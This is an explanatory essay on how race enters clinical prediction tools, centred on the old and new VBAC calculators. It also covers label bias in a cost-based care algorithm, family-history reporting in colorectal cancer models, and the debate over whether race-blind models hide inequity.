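For a 30-year-old woman with a BMI of 30 who has never given birth vaginally and whose first baby was lying feet first, age subtracts 1.17 and BMI subtracts 1.80, so w = 3.766 − 1.17 − 1.80 = 0.796. Since e^0.796 is about 2.22, her predicted chance of a vaginal birth is 2.22/3.22, or 68.9%. If her chart lists her as African American, w falls to 0.125 and her chance to 53.1%. If it lists her as Hispanic, w falls to 0.116 and her chance to 52.9%.

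Adding a fixed amount to w multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. Each race term cut the odds roughly in half. The African American term lowered a woman's score as much as 11 extra points of BMI or 17 extra years of age, and slightly more than the reduction for a stalled first labour. A Black woman whose first cesarean had nothing to do with how her labour went therefore got a lower score than a white woman of the same age and build whose labour had failed to progress.

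The effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. Halving the odds lowers a woman's predicted chance from 69% to 53%, but in the Health Department's example it lowers the chance of a woman with better prospects from 87.9% to 78.8%. The race term mattered most for women in the middle of the range, where doctors were most likely to be unsure what to advise.

### Why race was in the formula and marriage was not

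The group included race because white women in the data had succeeded more often. An observational study the developers cited had found that women who succeeded were also more likely to be married, privately insured and nonsmokers, but the calculator included none of these factors. When a regression includes race but omits insurance and marriage, the race coefficient includes any part of their effect that is correlated with race. The calculator gave an insured, married Black woman the same deduction as an uninsured, single one.

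Some obstetricians offered an anatomical explanation, that women who are not white more often have a less favourably shaped pelvis. Kimani (2024), in *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*, traces the idea to studies in the 1920s that treated white women's pelvises as the standard and other women's as deficient. The calculator's data contained no pelvic measurements and so could not support the claim. According to the Health Department's report, income, education and access to care are more likely explanations.

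Most other countries that use a version of the calculator leave out the race terms, according to Kimani. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, an account of a programme at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, adds that race and ethnicity were insignificant when researchers adapted the 2007 calculator abroad. This is weak evidence about American patients, because hospitals, insurance and the makeup of the population differ, but it fits poorly with an explanation based on anatomy.

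### How a cut-off turned a gap into different advice

In a follow-up study, Grobman's group looked at women who scored below 60%. Among those who tried labour, 3.1% had a serious complication or had a newborn who did, compared with 1.5% of those who scheduled a cesarean. The group and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists suggested that a planned cesarean might be safer for women with scores below 60% or 70%.

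In absolute numbers, of 1,000 low-scoring women who try labour, about 16 more will have a complication than if all had scheduled surgery, and several hundred will avoid an operation. Some women would accept that exchange, but some hospitals nevertheless turned the suggestion into a rule. At those hospitals, the 30-year-old in the example could choose for herself if she was recorded as white, because her score was 69%, but would be scheduled for surgery if she was recorded as Black, because her score was then 53%.

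Consumer Reports' *Taking Race Out of an Equation for Childbirth* describes Torri Mockler, whose mother is Black and Native American and whose father is white. In 2018 an obstetrician asked her race and chose "African American" for her. He told her the score was lower than he would have liked and pressed her to schedule a cesarean. When she and the reporter later re-entered her details, the calculator gave 49.5% with that label and 65.7% without it. She refused to schedule surgery but eventually had a cesarean after being transferred to another hospital.

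In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed evidence of how such rules work in practice. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites and recorded 14 prenatal visits. One obstetrician described a policy under which patients who scored below 63% had a cesarean and those above it could try labour. A site with a cut-off also ran a project to identify clinicians who might be supporting too many low-scoring women. A woman with one white and one Hispanic parent would have scored 40% or 56% depending on which box was ticked, and her doctor urged her to be sure about "Hispanic" because it would lower her score. Some clinicians had already begun to enter every patient as white or had stopped using the calculator.

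A Black patient called Destiny in the study had a score of 12%, found a doctor who supported her, and had a vaginal birth. Her case shows that a cut-off can deny a vaginal birth to women who would have had one. It does not show that the score was wrong, since about one in eight women with a score of 12% should succeed.

The interviews show how the calculator could change a patient's care, but not how often it did. Most of the patients came from two sites in Northern California that did not use cut-offs. A national survey of nurse-midwives that Rubashkin and colleagues cite gives some idea of scale. In that survey, 40% reported that the doctors they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported that cut-offs were used to discourage or prohibit VBAC.

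*Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, by Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues, summarises a chart review of 302 women who tried labour after a cesarean at Boston Medical Center. For the women who gave birth vaginally, the researchers calculated scores with and without race in the formula. With race included, 43.9% of the Black women and 44.6% of the Hispanic women in this group would have had unfavourable scores. Without it, the figures were 12.1% and 9.5%.

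These numbers alone don't show whether the new scores are accurate, because any change that raises scores will leave fewer of the women who gave birth vaginally below the line, even if the new scores are too high. One also needs to know how many of the women whose labours failed would have moved above it.

### The 2021 replacement

Darshali Vyas, then a medical student at Harvard, and several obstetricians published a critique of the race terms in 2019. Two years later Grobman's group released a new calculator without those terms. Grobman told Consumer Reports that a tool that ends up "solidifying a concept of race as biology" does fundamental harm. In December 2021 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the new version.

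As with the kidney equation, the group fitted a new model instead of just deleting race from the old one. They used the same registry of births from 1999 to 2002, with data on 11,687 women, 74% of whom had given birth vaginally. They used a random half of the women to choose the inputs and the other half to test the result. They did not consider race or ethnicity as inputs. They added treated chronic hypertension, meaning long-term high blood pressure for which the woman takes medication, because it predicted failed attempts at vaginal birth. They also replaced BMI with weight and height.

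Medical Algorithms' *Model of Grobman et al for predicting vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* lists the new coefficients. The table converts both sets into multipliers of the odds of success. Because the 2007 formula used BMI, the table gives its weight and height figures for a woman who is 163 cm tall and weighs 80 kg.

| Difference between two otherwise similar women | 2007 calculator | 2021 calculator |
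|---|---|---|
| 10 years older | × 0.68 | × 0.79 |
| 10 kg heavier | × 0.80 | × 0.79 |
| 10 cm taller | × 1.22 | × 1.75 |
| Vaginal birth before the cesarean only | × 2.43 | × 2.38 |
| Vaginal birth since the cesarean | × 6.63 | × 6.48 |
| First cesarean because labour stalled | × 0.53 | × 0.55 |
| African American | × 0.51 | no term |
| Hispanic | × 0.51 | no term |
| Takes medication for chronic hypertension | no term | × 0.38 |

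Most of the terms changed little. Height now counts for much more, and hypertension lowers the predicted chance of a vaginal birth more than race did. Hypertension would reduce a woman's chance from 69% to about 46%.

The new calculator matches the 2007 version on discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. If one picks at random a woman who had a vaginal birth and a woman who did not, either calculator gives the first woman the higher score 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The group also described the new calculator's calibration as excellent.

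Neither result shows that the predictions are accurate within each racial group. A model can be well calibrated overall while overestimating one group's chances and underestimating another's, and modest errors of this kind hardly affect discrimination, which measures how well the model ranks patients. The argument for race-aware prediction here is that if Black women's labours still end in cesarean more often for reasons the new inputs don't capture, the race-blind score will overstate their chances of vaginal birth, and more of them will go through the riskiest sequence, a long labour followed by surgery.

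The data are also more than 20 years old. The MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page, which now hosts the calculator, carries a warning not to base a decision on it alone. The 60% threshold came from scores that included race, and it did not change in 2021 when many Black and Hispanic women's scores rose. Rubashkin and colleagues suggest that researchers recheck the finding about complications with a race-neutral model.

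### How the race terms hold up against later births

There is little outside evidence on accuracy. Rubashkin and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of the old calculator with and without the patient's race as a sign that removing race may not affect accuracy.

National birth records offer a rough check on the old formula. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports the share of trials of labour that succeeded after the revision: 77.2% for white women, 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women. Black women's odds of success were about 0.6 times those of white women, not far from the 0.51 in the old formula. Hispanic women's odds were about 0.89 times those of white women, far above the formula's 0.51. Asian women, for whom the old calculator made no deduction, had a lower success rate than Hispanic women.

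These raw rates are not adjusted for age, weight or earlier births, and a group in which more women have already given birth vaginally will succeed more often. Even so, they suggest that the Hispanic term described the women in one set of hospitals around 2000 better than it describes Hispanic women now, whereas a difference caused by anatomy should have been more stable.

### What happened after the change

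Few studies have looked at what happened to patients. Two compare births before and after the revision, and neither tracks complications.

Hikade and colleagues used national data and an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and tests whether the actual rates afterwards depart from it. After the revision, the rates of trial of labour and of VBAC were between 0.99 and 1.04 times what the earlier trend predicted, both in the whole population and in each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. None of the differences was distinguishable from chance.

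If the race terms had been keeping large numbers of Black and Hispanic women from trying labour, removing them should have led to some rise in attempts. There are several possible reasons why it did not. Some clinicians had stopped entering race before 2021, and others may have kept using the old version, which some hospitals had built into their record systems. The method also detects abrupt changes better than slow ones. Finally, the calculator may never have decided many births, because the patient's wishes and the hospital's policy mattered more.

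Foley and colleagues found more encouraging results in one health system in a mid-sized city. They reviewed 1,905 births between 2017 and 2024 to women with one earlier cesarean. The share of women who tried labour rose from 33% before February 2020 to 45% from June 2021 onward. They link the increase to the new calculator.

Their own figures make that doubtful. The share of women who tried labour rose by about 12 percentage points in both groups, from 46.7% to 59.0% among Black women and from 27.9% to 40.0% among white women. The deduction had never applied to white women, so removing it cannot explain their increase. Something else, such as new staff or a change in counselling, probably raised the rate in both groups.

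The study is more useful for its data on success rates. The next table shows the share of women in each group who tried labour over the whole period, and the share of those who succeeded. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Group | Tried labour | Succeeded, of those who tried | Vaginal births per 100 eligible women | Labours ending in cesarean per 100 eligible women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
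| White | 33.8% | 75.1% | 25 | 8 |
| Black | 51.9% | 65.6% | 34 | 18 |
| Asian | 38.4% | 58.1% | 22 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 46.0% | 77.2% | 36 | 10 |

Black women had the lower success rate but more vaginal births, because so many more of them attempted labour. They also had more than twice as many failed labours. The success rate alone shows neither fact, and it also depends on which women attempt labour. If only the most promising third of one group attempts labour and half of another group does, the women attempting it in the second group will probably include more with poor odds, and their success rate will be lower even if the two groups are otherwise alike.

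Preferences may explain part of the difference in attempts. In one analysis that Rubashkin cites, 75% of Black women and 54% of Hispanic women preferred VBAC, compared with 43% of white women. He suggests that one reason for these different preferences is unequal treatment after the first cesarean, which can make recovery harder.

The best evidence on complications compares types of birth, not outcomes before and after the calculator changed. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* looked at life-threatening complications in women with an earlier cesarean. Black and white women had similar rates after a VBAC. Black and Latina women had higher rates after a planned cesarean than after a VBAC, while white women had about the same rate after either. If these findings hold, the old calculator steered Black and Latina women towards surgery, which was comparatively worse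 for them.

That conclusion needs a caution, because a woman can choose to attempt a VBAC but cannot be sure of having one. Women whose attempts fail are counted separately, under unplanned cesarean, where Black women had the highest estimated rate of severe complications of any group. A fair comparison would set all trials of labour against all planned cesareans.

### Why success rates differ

Where women give birth is part of the answer. From 2016 to 2021, a trial of labour was available in only 16% of US counties, and access was especially poor in much of the South and Midwest, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Limited labor after c-section reported in most counties*. About half of rural hospitals do not offer it. In hospitals that do, the culture still affects how long staff wait before operating.

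Clinicians' judgment during labour is harder to measure. Two doctors can look at the same slow labour, or the same dip in the baby's heart rate, and disagree about whether to continue. If clinicians are quicker to move to a cesarean when the woman is Black, Black women will have a lower success rate, and a model trained on those births will predict a lower chance of success for them.

Foley and colleagues examined this using the reasons recorded in patients' charts. They stress that "maternal status", a label covering exhaustion, a torn scar and a patient's wish to stop, appeared more often as the reason for Black women's failed labours than for white women's. The label is suspiciously vague, but it accounts for only 11 failed labours in the entire study, five of them Black women's. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* shows a larger contrast in its tables.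 Among failed labours with a recorded reason, worry about the baby's condition was the reason for about 19 of 41 among Black women and about 32 of 104 among white women. That could mean that Black women's babies were in more distress, or that clinicians reacted sooner to the same signs. The charts can't be used to tell which, because the clinician who made the decision also wrote down the reason.

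Insurance and money matter too, though their effects can differ by race. Foley and colleagues cite research in which white women who paid for the birth themselves were more likely to try labour, while Black women who did so were less likely. Illness also plays some part. Doctors and midwives told Consumer Reports that Black women are more likely to enter pregnancy with conditions that make a vaginal birth riskier.

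Nobody has yet divided the gap among these causes. Doing so would take a study that records what each hospital allows, how each labour progressed and when the clinician decided to stop, and then compares women with similar labours.

### Weight, blood pressure and the first cesarean

Rubashkin argues that the new calculator is still not neutral, because BMI and hypertension partly reflect how people live and how others treat them. He cites a study in which women in neighbourhoods with more police killings had higher rates of hypertension and obesity. If these inputs cluster Black and Hispanic women's scores at the low end, using a cut-off will still lead to more repeat cesareans among them, and the reason will appear to be the patient's own health rather than the conditions that shaped it.

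He offers this as a possibility, without data on how the new scores are distributed. The Boston figures suggest that far fewer Black and Hispanic women now fall below the line. But a Black woman who takes blood-pressure medication may have gained little, because the new penalty for treated hypertension is larger than the old one for race. Height should be examined too, because it may now lower Hispanic women's scores in part as the Hispanic term did. Hispanic women in the United States are on average several centimetres shorter than white women, and at the same weight, being five centimetres shorter lowers the odds of success by about a quarter.

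Still, these inputs differ from race in ways that matter to a patient. A nurse can measure them, and each has a plausible connection to labour. They also vary among Black women as much as among anyone else, so the calculator no longer lowers a healthy Black woman's score because other Black women are ill. The objection is strongest when clinicians treat the score as a rule and weakest when they use it to start a conversation with the patient.

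The hypertension term counts only hypertension that a doctor has diagnosed and treated. A woman with the same blood pressure but no regular doctor gets a better score, though her labour is presumably no safer.

Rubashkin's most important point may be that the calculator treats every first cesarean as necessary. Research he cites suggests that Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary first cesareans. If a doctor gave up too early on a woman's first labour and recorded "arrest", the formula cuts her predicted odds of a vaginal birth next time nearly in half. It treats the doctor's decision as a characteristic of the patient, and the next clinician sees only the score.

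### Where race counts towards treatment

Preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy in which blood pressure rises dangerously and organs such as the kidneys and liver can fail. Low-dose aspirin, taken daily from about the 12th week, lowers the risk by roughly 15%. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises doctors on prevention, recommended it for women with one major risk factor, such as diabetes or chronic hypertension, or at least two moderate ones. The moderate factors include a first pregnancy, obesity, being 35 or older, low income and being Black. The panel attributed the higher risk associated with the last two to social and historical inequities, not biology.

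A healthy 28-year-old white woman in her first pregnancy has one moderate risk factor, so her doctor may consider aspirin, while a Black woman with the same history has two, so her doctor should recommend it.

The Fetal Medicine Foundation, a charity in London, uses ethnicity in a more elaborate first-trimester model of preeclampsia risk. The model assumes that any woman would develop preeclampsia if her pregnancy lasted long enough, and estimates when. Her risk is the chance that this would happen before she gives birth. Chronic hypertension and Black or South Asian ethnicity both move the estimated date earlier. The model then adjusts the estimate using her blood pressure, the blood flow to the uterus and the level of a protein from the placenta. In a 2017 trial, doctors used this method to select women at high risk. Preeclampsia leading to a birth before 37 weeks occurred in 1.6% of those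 who took aspirin and 4.3% of those who took a placebo.

The aspirin guidance uses race as the 2007 birth calculator did, as a stand-in for unmeasured causes, and the Task Force agrees with the calculator's critics that those causes are social. But the consequences of an error differ. A Black woman wrongly counted as high risk under the aspirin guidance takes a cheap and fairly safe pill, while one wrongly given a low score by the birth calculator could lose the chance to labour at all.

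But extra treatment is not always a benefit. Kimani describes draft guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence proposing that doctors consider inducing labour at 39 weeks for women from Black, Asian and other minority backgrounds, even in uncomplicated pregnancies, when white women would wait until 41. The proposal aimed to protect women at higher risk. Induction is a much larger intervention than a daily aspirin, and some clinicians objected that the proposal again used race as a proxy for social and medical factors.

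## How can a model that ignores race hide an inequity?

The race-blind birth calculator can carry a doctor's hasty decision in one labour into the advice for the next, without any mention of race. Some critics believe that race-blind models have this weakness in general. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Differences in health between racial groups partly reflect unequal living conditions and unequal medical care.
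2. A model built on health records absorbs these inequities even without race as an input, because other variables carry them.
3. Since race is not an input, the model's results look neutral.
4. Doctors and hospitals therefore act on the results without asking what caused the differences.

Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020) supply part of this concealment argument in *From race-based to race-conscious medicine*. They argue that racism, rather than race, is a key determinant of illness. They criticise race-based medicine, which turns research that treats race as a biological variable into rules for treating patients. Under their alternative, race-conscious medicine, doctors would take account of how structural racism affects health rather than ignore race. They might ask a patient about experiences of discrimination and refer them to a support service. A medical note might begin "Spanish-speaking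 woman aged 41" instead of "Black woman aged 41", because a language barrier can affect her care and a clinic can do something about it.

Cerdeña and colleagues want clinics to abandon race-adjusted formulas or replace them with more precise tools. They also want researchers to measure the obstacles that overlap with race, such as poor transport, pollution and neighbourhood violence. Removing race from a hospital's software would therefore accomplish only part of what they propose.

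The most direct claim about masking comes from the legal scholar Bridges (2024), who argues in *Race in the Machine* that medical AI will probably perpetuate unequal care "while masking the same". She traces the bias to choices in model design, unrepresentative data, records of unequal treatment and the myth that race is biological, so her warning applies to models with or without a race input. Her main concern is that patients do not know when AI informs their care. She cites a Minnesota health system that used AI to inform discharge plans for tens of thousands of hospital patients, few if any of whom knew. She wants doctors to tell patients when they have used such a tool and how racial disparities may have affected its accuracy.

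Computer scientists call withholding race from a model "fairness through unawareness". *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the practice as intuitive but naive. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend and does not use race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. This gap alone does not prove that the tool hides an inequity, because if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, even a well calibrated score will rate more of its members as high risk, including many who never reoffend. Identifying a hidden inequity requires finding how it entered the model.

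### Predicting the wrong outcome

Anna and Brenda are hypothetical patients, both 58, with diabetes, high blood pressure and early heart failure. Anna has good insurance and lives ten minutes from her doctor. In a year she visits her doctor six times, sees two specialists and fills every prescription, and her care costs $9,000. Brenda works hourly shifts, and the nearest clinic that accepts her insurance is 90 minutes away by bus. She goes twice and never sees a specialist, so her care costs $4,000.

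Their hospital wants to offer a nurse's help to the patients who need it most. It uses software to predict each patient's costs for the next year, and it enrols everyone above $8,000. If nothing changes in the women's lives, the software will correctly predict about $9,000 for Anna and $4,000 for Brenda, so only Anna will get the nurse. Nobody has entered either woman's race, but if patients in Brenda's position are more often Black than those in Anna's, the programme will pass over Black patients who need it. Comparing predicted and actual costs, even for years, would not reveal the problem.

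This is label bias. The label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict, and here they used cost as a stand-in for need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) found this problem in commercial software that affected millions of patients. Hospitals used the software to choose people for care management programmes, in which nurses, social workers and community health workers help patients with complex illnesses. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and medications. Patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile qualified for the programmes.

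The researchers had data on 49,618 patients, 12.3% of them Black, according to Chen and colleagues. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same in the following year, so the software was well calibrated for cost, but the Black patients were sicker. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a 2024 review of the dispute by Coots, Linn and colleagues, reports that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 26% more chronic illnesses. The difference arose because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers suggested several reasons for this, including the correlation between race and income, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

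The true gap in illness may be larger than 26%. Researchers can count only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often are more likely to have undiagnosed ones.

Obermeyer's group projected that if Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, the share of Black patients among those selected for help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The group took its findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

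Adding race to the software would have done little good because its cost predictions were already about right for both groups. The remedy was to predict something closer to illness, which a model can do without knowing anyone's race. But the researchers needed to know patients' race to find the problem.

Other race-blind tools have had poor targets. The Framingham Risk Score, an early heart disease calculator, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients, according to Coots and colleagues. But it left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor who used it to judge the risk of heart trouble in general would have underestimated Black patients' risk. Diabetes models can have a similar problem if researchers train them on whether people say a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes. Such a model will predict diagnosis, and groups with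 less access to doctors will appear healthier than they are. Coots and colleagues avoided this by using a survey that also tested participants' blood.

Race-aware models can have label bias too. One lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. A model that takes this into account could give a Black smoker lower priority for screening because he is more likely to die early from other causes.

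There may be many more cases that nobody has audited. The ACLU (2025) reports that an AI tool meant to give extra care to new mothers at risk of postpartum depression directed care away from Black mothers. Doctors record depression only when somebody notices it or the mother mentions it, so a model that predicts recorded cases can reproduce any difference in who gets asked about it.

### When the same answer means different things

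Sometimes a model predicts the right outcome, but from information that is more reliable for some patients than for others. Doctors ask whether a parent, brother or sister has had cancer because this often means the patient is at higher risk. A "no" is reassuring if the patient knows her family's medical history, but much less so if she never learned what her father died of, or if nobody asked her and a clerk left the box blank. A race-blind model gives all these answers the same weight.

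The quality of family history records varies by group. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) found disparities in recorded family history by patients' sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language in two large US health systems.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how adjusting for race affects predictions of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited at community health centres in 12 southeastern states. About 69% were Black and the rest white. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed the disease. Yet only 5.9% of Black participants reported that a parent or sibling had had it, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Another 7.2%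 of Black participants and 4.4% of white participants said they did not know.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. The researchers then built two models from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One was race-blind, and the other included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ between Black and white participants. The table gives the odds each model assigned, relative to an otherwise identical white participant who reported no family history.

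| Participant | Race-blind model | Race-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model averages two different relationships between family history and cancer risk. It gives too little weight to a white participant's family history, and it treats a Black participant's report of no family history as just as reassuring as a white participant's. As a result, it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one. Doctors using the race-blind score to decide whom to screen would have offered screening to fewer Black patients, even though Black patients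 had the higher cancer rate.

The race-aware model's main improvement was in the level of risk it gave each group. It was only slightly better at telling which individuals would get cancer. On the ranking measure that Grobman's group used for the birth calculators, it scored 61.1% for Black participants, against 60.8% for the race-blind model.

Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reporting of family history was an important cause of the difference, though they accept that other statistical effects may have contributed. Under-reporting can't be the whole explanation. If an affected relative really raised a Black person's odds by 74%, as for white participants, and the only problem were that some Black participants didn't report one, those participants would raise the average risk of the group reporting no family history. That would make family history look less important. But to reduce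 its apparent effect from 74% to even 29%, the upper end of the study's margin of error for Black participants, almost half of the Black participants who reported no affected relative would need to have one. That is implausible when only 8.4% of white participants reported one.

So some of the "yes" answers may also be wrong, or something besides poor records may be involved. For instance, if Black participants had less access to screening, they might develop so many preventable cancers that inherited risk accounted for a smaller share of the total. The finding held when the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance, but these are rough measures of the care a person receives. The race-aware model would still have been the better guide to whom to screen in this population, but it doesn't explain why Black participants who reported no family history had 38% higher odds of cancer.

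### Variables that stand in for race

Race can also affect a model's results through a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens in software that schedules medical appointments.

Because some patients don't turn up, many clinics put two people in the same slot. Scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of coming and then looks for a schedule that limits waiting for both patients and doctors. Suppose some patients have a 90% chance of coming and others 60%. If the software puts two of the 90% patients together, both will arrive 81% of the time and one will have to wait. If it puts two of the 60% patients together, both will arrive only 36% of the time, so it is efficient to double-book the patients who are less likely to come. But when one of them does come, there is a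 60% chance that the other will be there too.

Patients with low incomes miss more appointments, and Black Americans are more likely to have low incomes. Shanklin and colleagues report that the scheduling software overwhelmingly gave Black patients the slots with longer waits, though its predictions were technically accurate. Patients who keep getting these slots may stop seeking care, and their records will then make them look even less reliable.

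Leaving race out does not prevent this, because postcode, income and employment are correlated with race. Removing those too makes the predictions worse, because they help predict who will come. Shanklin and colleagues found it better to leave the predictions alone and change the rule for assigning slots. The new rule took race into account so that Black patients would not wait longer than others. It eliminated the disparity, and the schedules were about as efficient as before.

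Medical inputs are harder to judge, because a variable can be correlated with race and still matter in its own right. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues cite evidence that higher rates of chronic hypertension explained the differences in risk among Black and Hispanic women, and they present the new birth calculator's hypertension term as a good example of replacing race with a real cause. But the term does not explain why more Black women have hypertension. Coots and colleagues point out that Grobman's group did not report the new calculator's accuracy for each racial group. Those who argue that race-blind models conceal inequity warn about this kind of omission, since a reader could easily have taken the removal of race as proof that the calculator was now fair to everyone.

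With medical images, developers may not know which features stand in for race. Simonite (2021), in *These Algorithms Look at X-Rays—and Somehow Detect Your Race*, described an early study in which algorithms recognised patients' race from scans, though the researchers weren't sure what cues they used. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) noted that some models can do this with high accuracy from chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds, in which people can see no sign of race. *Data over dialogue* (2025) concludes from this research that removing race from the training data is often ineffective.

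Researchers do know the source in one case. Laboratories stain tissue samples before examining them under a microscope, and the intensity of the stain differs between hospitals, which also serve different populations. According to Chen and colleagues, stain intensity alone could predict patients' ethnicity in a large US collection of cancer samples. The signal came from the laboratory rather than the patients' bodies. A model trained to recognise cancer in such samples could learn to associate a hospital's stain with how often its patients have the disease.

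Researchers have shown that a model can be trained to recognise race in an X-ray, but this doesn't establish that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race. That has to be tested separately. Error rates are a clearer warning sign. Chen and colleagues cite research in which chest X-ray models missed diagnoses disproportionately often in Hispanic patients, which they link to insurance type and possible lack of access to care. These errors matter whether or not the model has inferred a patient's ethnicity. The term "race-blind" is also not very informative for a model that works from images, because developers can't remove race from an X-ray the way they can delete a column from a spreadsheet.

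### The case for removal

People who favour removing race reply that the old coefficients hid inequity too, by presenting it as biology. Vyas and colleagues warned that a doctor who uses a race-adjusted tool may see disparities as "immutable facts rather than as injustices that require intervention". The philosopher of science Zinhle Mncube makes the same case about the old birth calculator in *Race, Risk, and the VBAC Calculator* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She also objects that a Black woman usually did not know her race was part of the calculation, and so could not contest it.

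The American Heart Association's heart failure score may be another example. Its race term reflects hospital data in which Black patients died less often. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because patients who have already seen a heart specialist are more likely to be admitted to a hospital's cardiology service, and fewer Black patients have seen one. The Black patients who were admitted may therefore have had better access to care and a lower risk of dying. If so, the race term makes unequal access to care look like a lower risk of death from heart failure among Black people. A hospital that serves poorer patients could use the score and underestimate the risk to its Black patients.

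This reply seems right about causes. A race coefficient doesn't explain a disparity, and neither does leaving one out. Including race is also not a remedy in itself, though supporters of race-aware models sometimes write as though it were. *Data over dialogue* quotes Anirban Basu's claim that "failure to include race corrections will propagate systemic inequities and discrimination" in diagnostic models. That claim is too strong, because a race correction could not have fixed the cost software. *Data over dialogue* adds that race corrections have historically tended to make disparities worse.

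A race term is usually easier to find than a biased target or a proxy. Vyas and colleagues identified 13 race-adjusted tools from published formulas. In *Abolish race correction* (2021), the law professor Dorothy Roberts recalls learning of the kidney multiplier when her daughter sent her routine blood results, which listed one number for African Americans and another for everybody else. Nobody could have found the bias in the cost software by reading a laboratory report.

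Chloe, a Black woman interviewed by Rubashkin and colleagues, had a score of 25%. When she asked about a vaginal birth, her obstetrician said they would schedule a cesarean. She had to press for the reasons before the doctor listed her weight, her age and the fact that she was African American. With the race-blind calculator, the doctor could list her weight, her age and her stalled first labour. Her score might well be higher, but if an unequal decision in her first labour had lowered it, she would not learn this from the doctor's answer.

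Advocates also reply that removing race was meant to stop a harm, not to cure a disparity. Mncube calls its removal from the birth calculator right but not sufficient. Rubashkin and colleagues expect the change to reduce the calculator's worst effects even if racism continues to operate in less obvious ways. On this view, the concealment argument is a reason for doing more after removing race, not for putting it back. A woman whose score falls below a hospital's cut-off only because of her recorded race has a complaint whether or not anyone can explain why cesarean rates differ.

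This reply is strong where the race term kept patients from something they wanted or needed, as it could in the birth calculator. It is weaker where the term brought people more care. In the colorectal cancer study, removing race would have put fewer Black patients forward for screening, which is a new harm as well as a failure to fix an old one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a study of equity in welfare economics, argues that advocates of removal have not made clear why race should be unacceptable as a predictor if it is a social construct, and that there has been little empirical research on how removing race affects the disparities that concern them.

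### Where the argument fits

The argument that race-blind models hide inequity works best for models with many inputs that depend on a person's past care, such as insurance claims. It applies poorly to the 2021 kidney equation, because the equation has so few inputs that income, insurance or earlier treatment can have little effect on the result, and because nobody knows whether the racial difference in creatinine is an inequity. Lung formulas that average across races instead hide an assumption about how much of a racial difference comes from harmful conditions.

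A race-blind kidney equation could still hide a decision about fairness. Black patients may deserve higher priority for transplants because of past delays in their care. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might choose more equal allocation even if a healthier Black patient sometimes gets a kidney before a sicker white one. But they think policymakers should make that choice explicitly. If an equation makes allocation more equal by underestimating Black patients' kidney function, the policy looks like a laboratory measurement, and the same underestimate can lead to unnecessary treatment outside transplantation.

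The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that doctors stop asking about causes because race was removed from the formula. None of the studies above compares doctors who use race-blind scores with doctors who use race-adjusted ones. The limited evidence suggests that doctors did not ask much before either. The Bixby Center's *How the vaginal birth after cesarean section calculator “automates” racism*, a summary of the interviews by Rubashkin and colleagues, quotes a specialist who felt "indoctrinated to the calculator" during training, when race was still an input, without any discussion of why its steps mattered. Doctors may tend to accept a calculator's number whatever its inputs are.

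After race is removed from a formula, researchers can still study the cause of a disparity by comparing how doctors treat different groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States* reports that first cesareans had become more common among Black women by 2012 and that the gap had widened further by 2021, even though the overall cesarean rate fell. The figures do not show how many of those operations were unnecessary, but they do show a difference that the birth calculator takes as given. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, apply causal methods to racial differences in intensive care outcomes.

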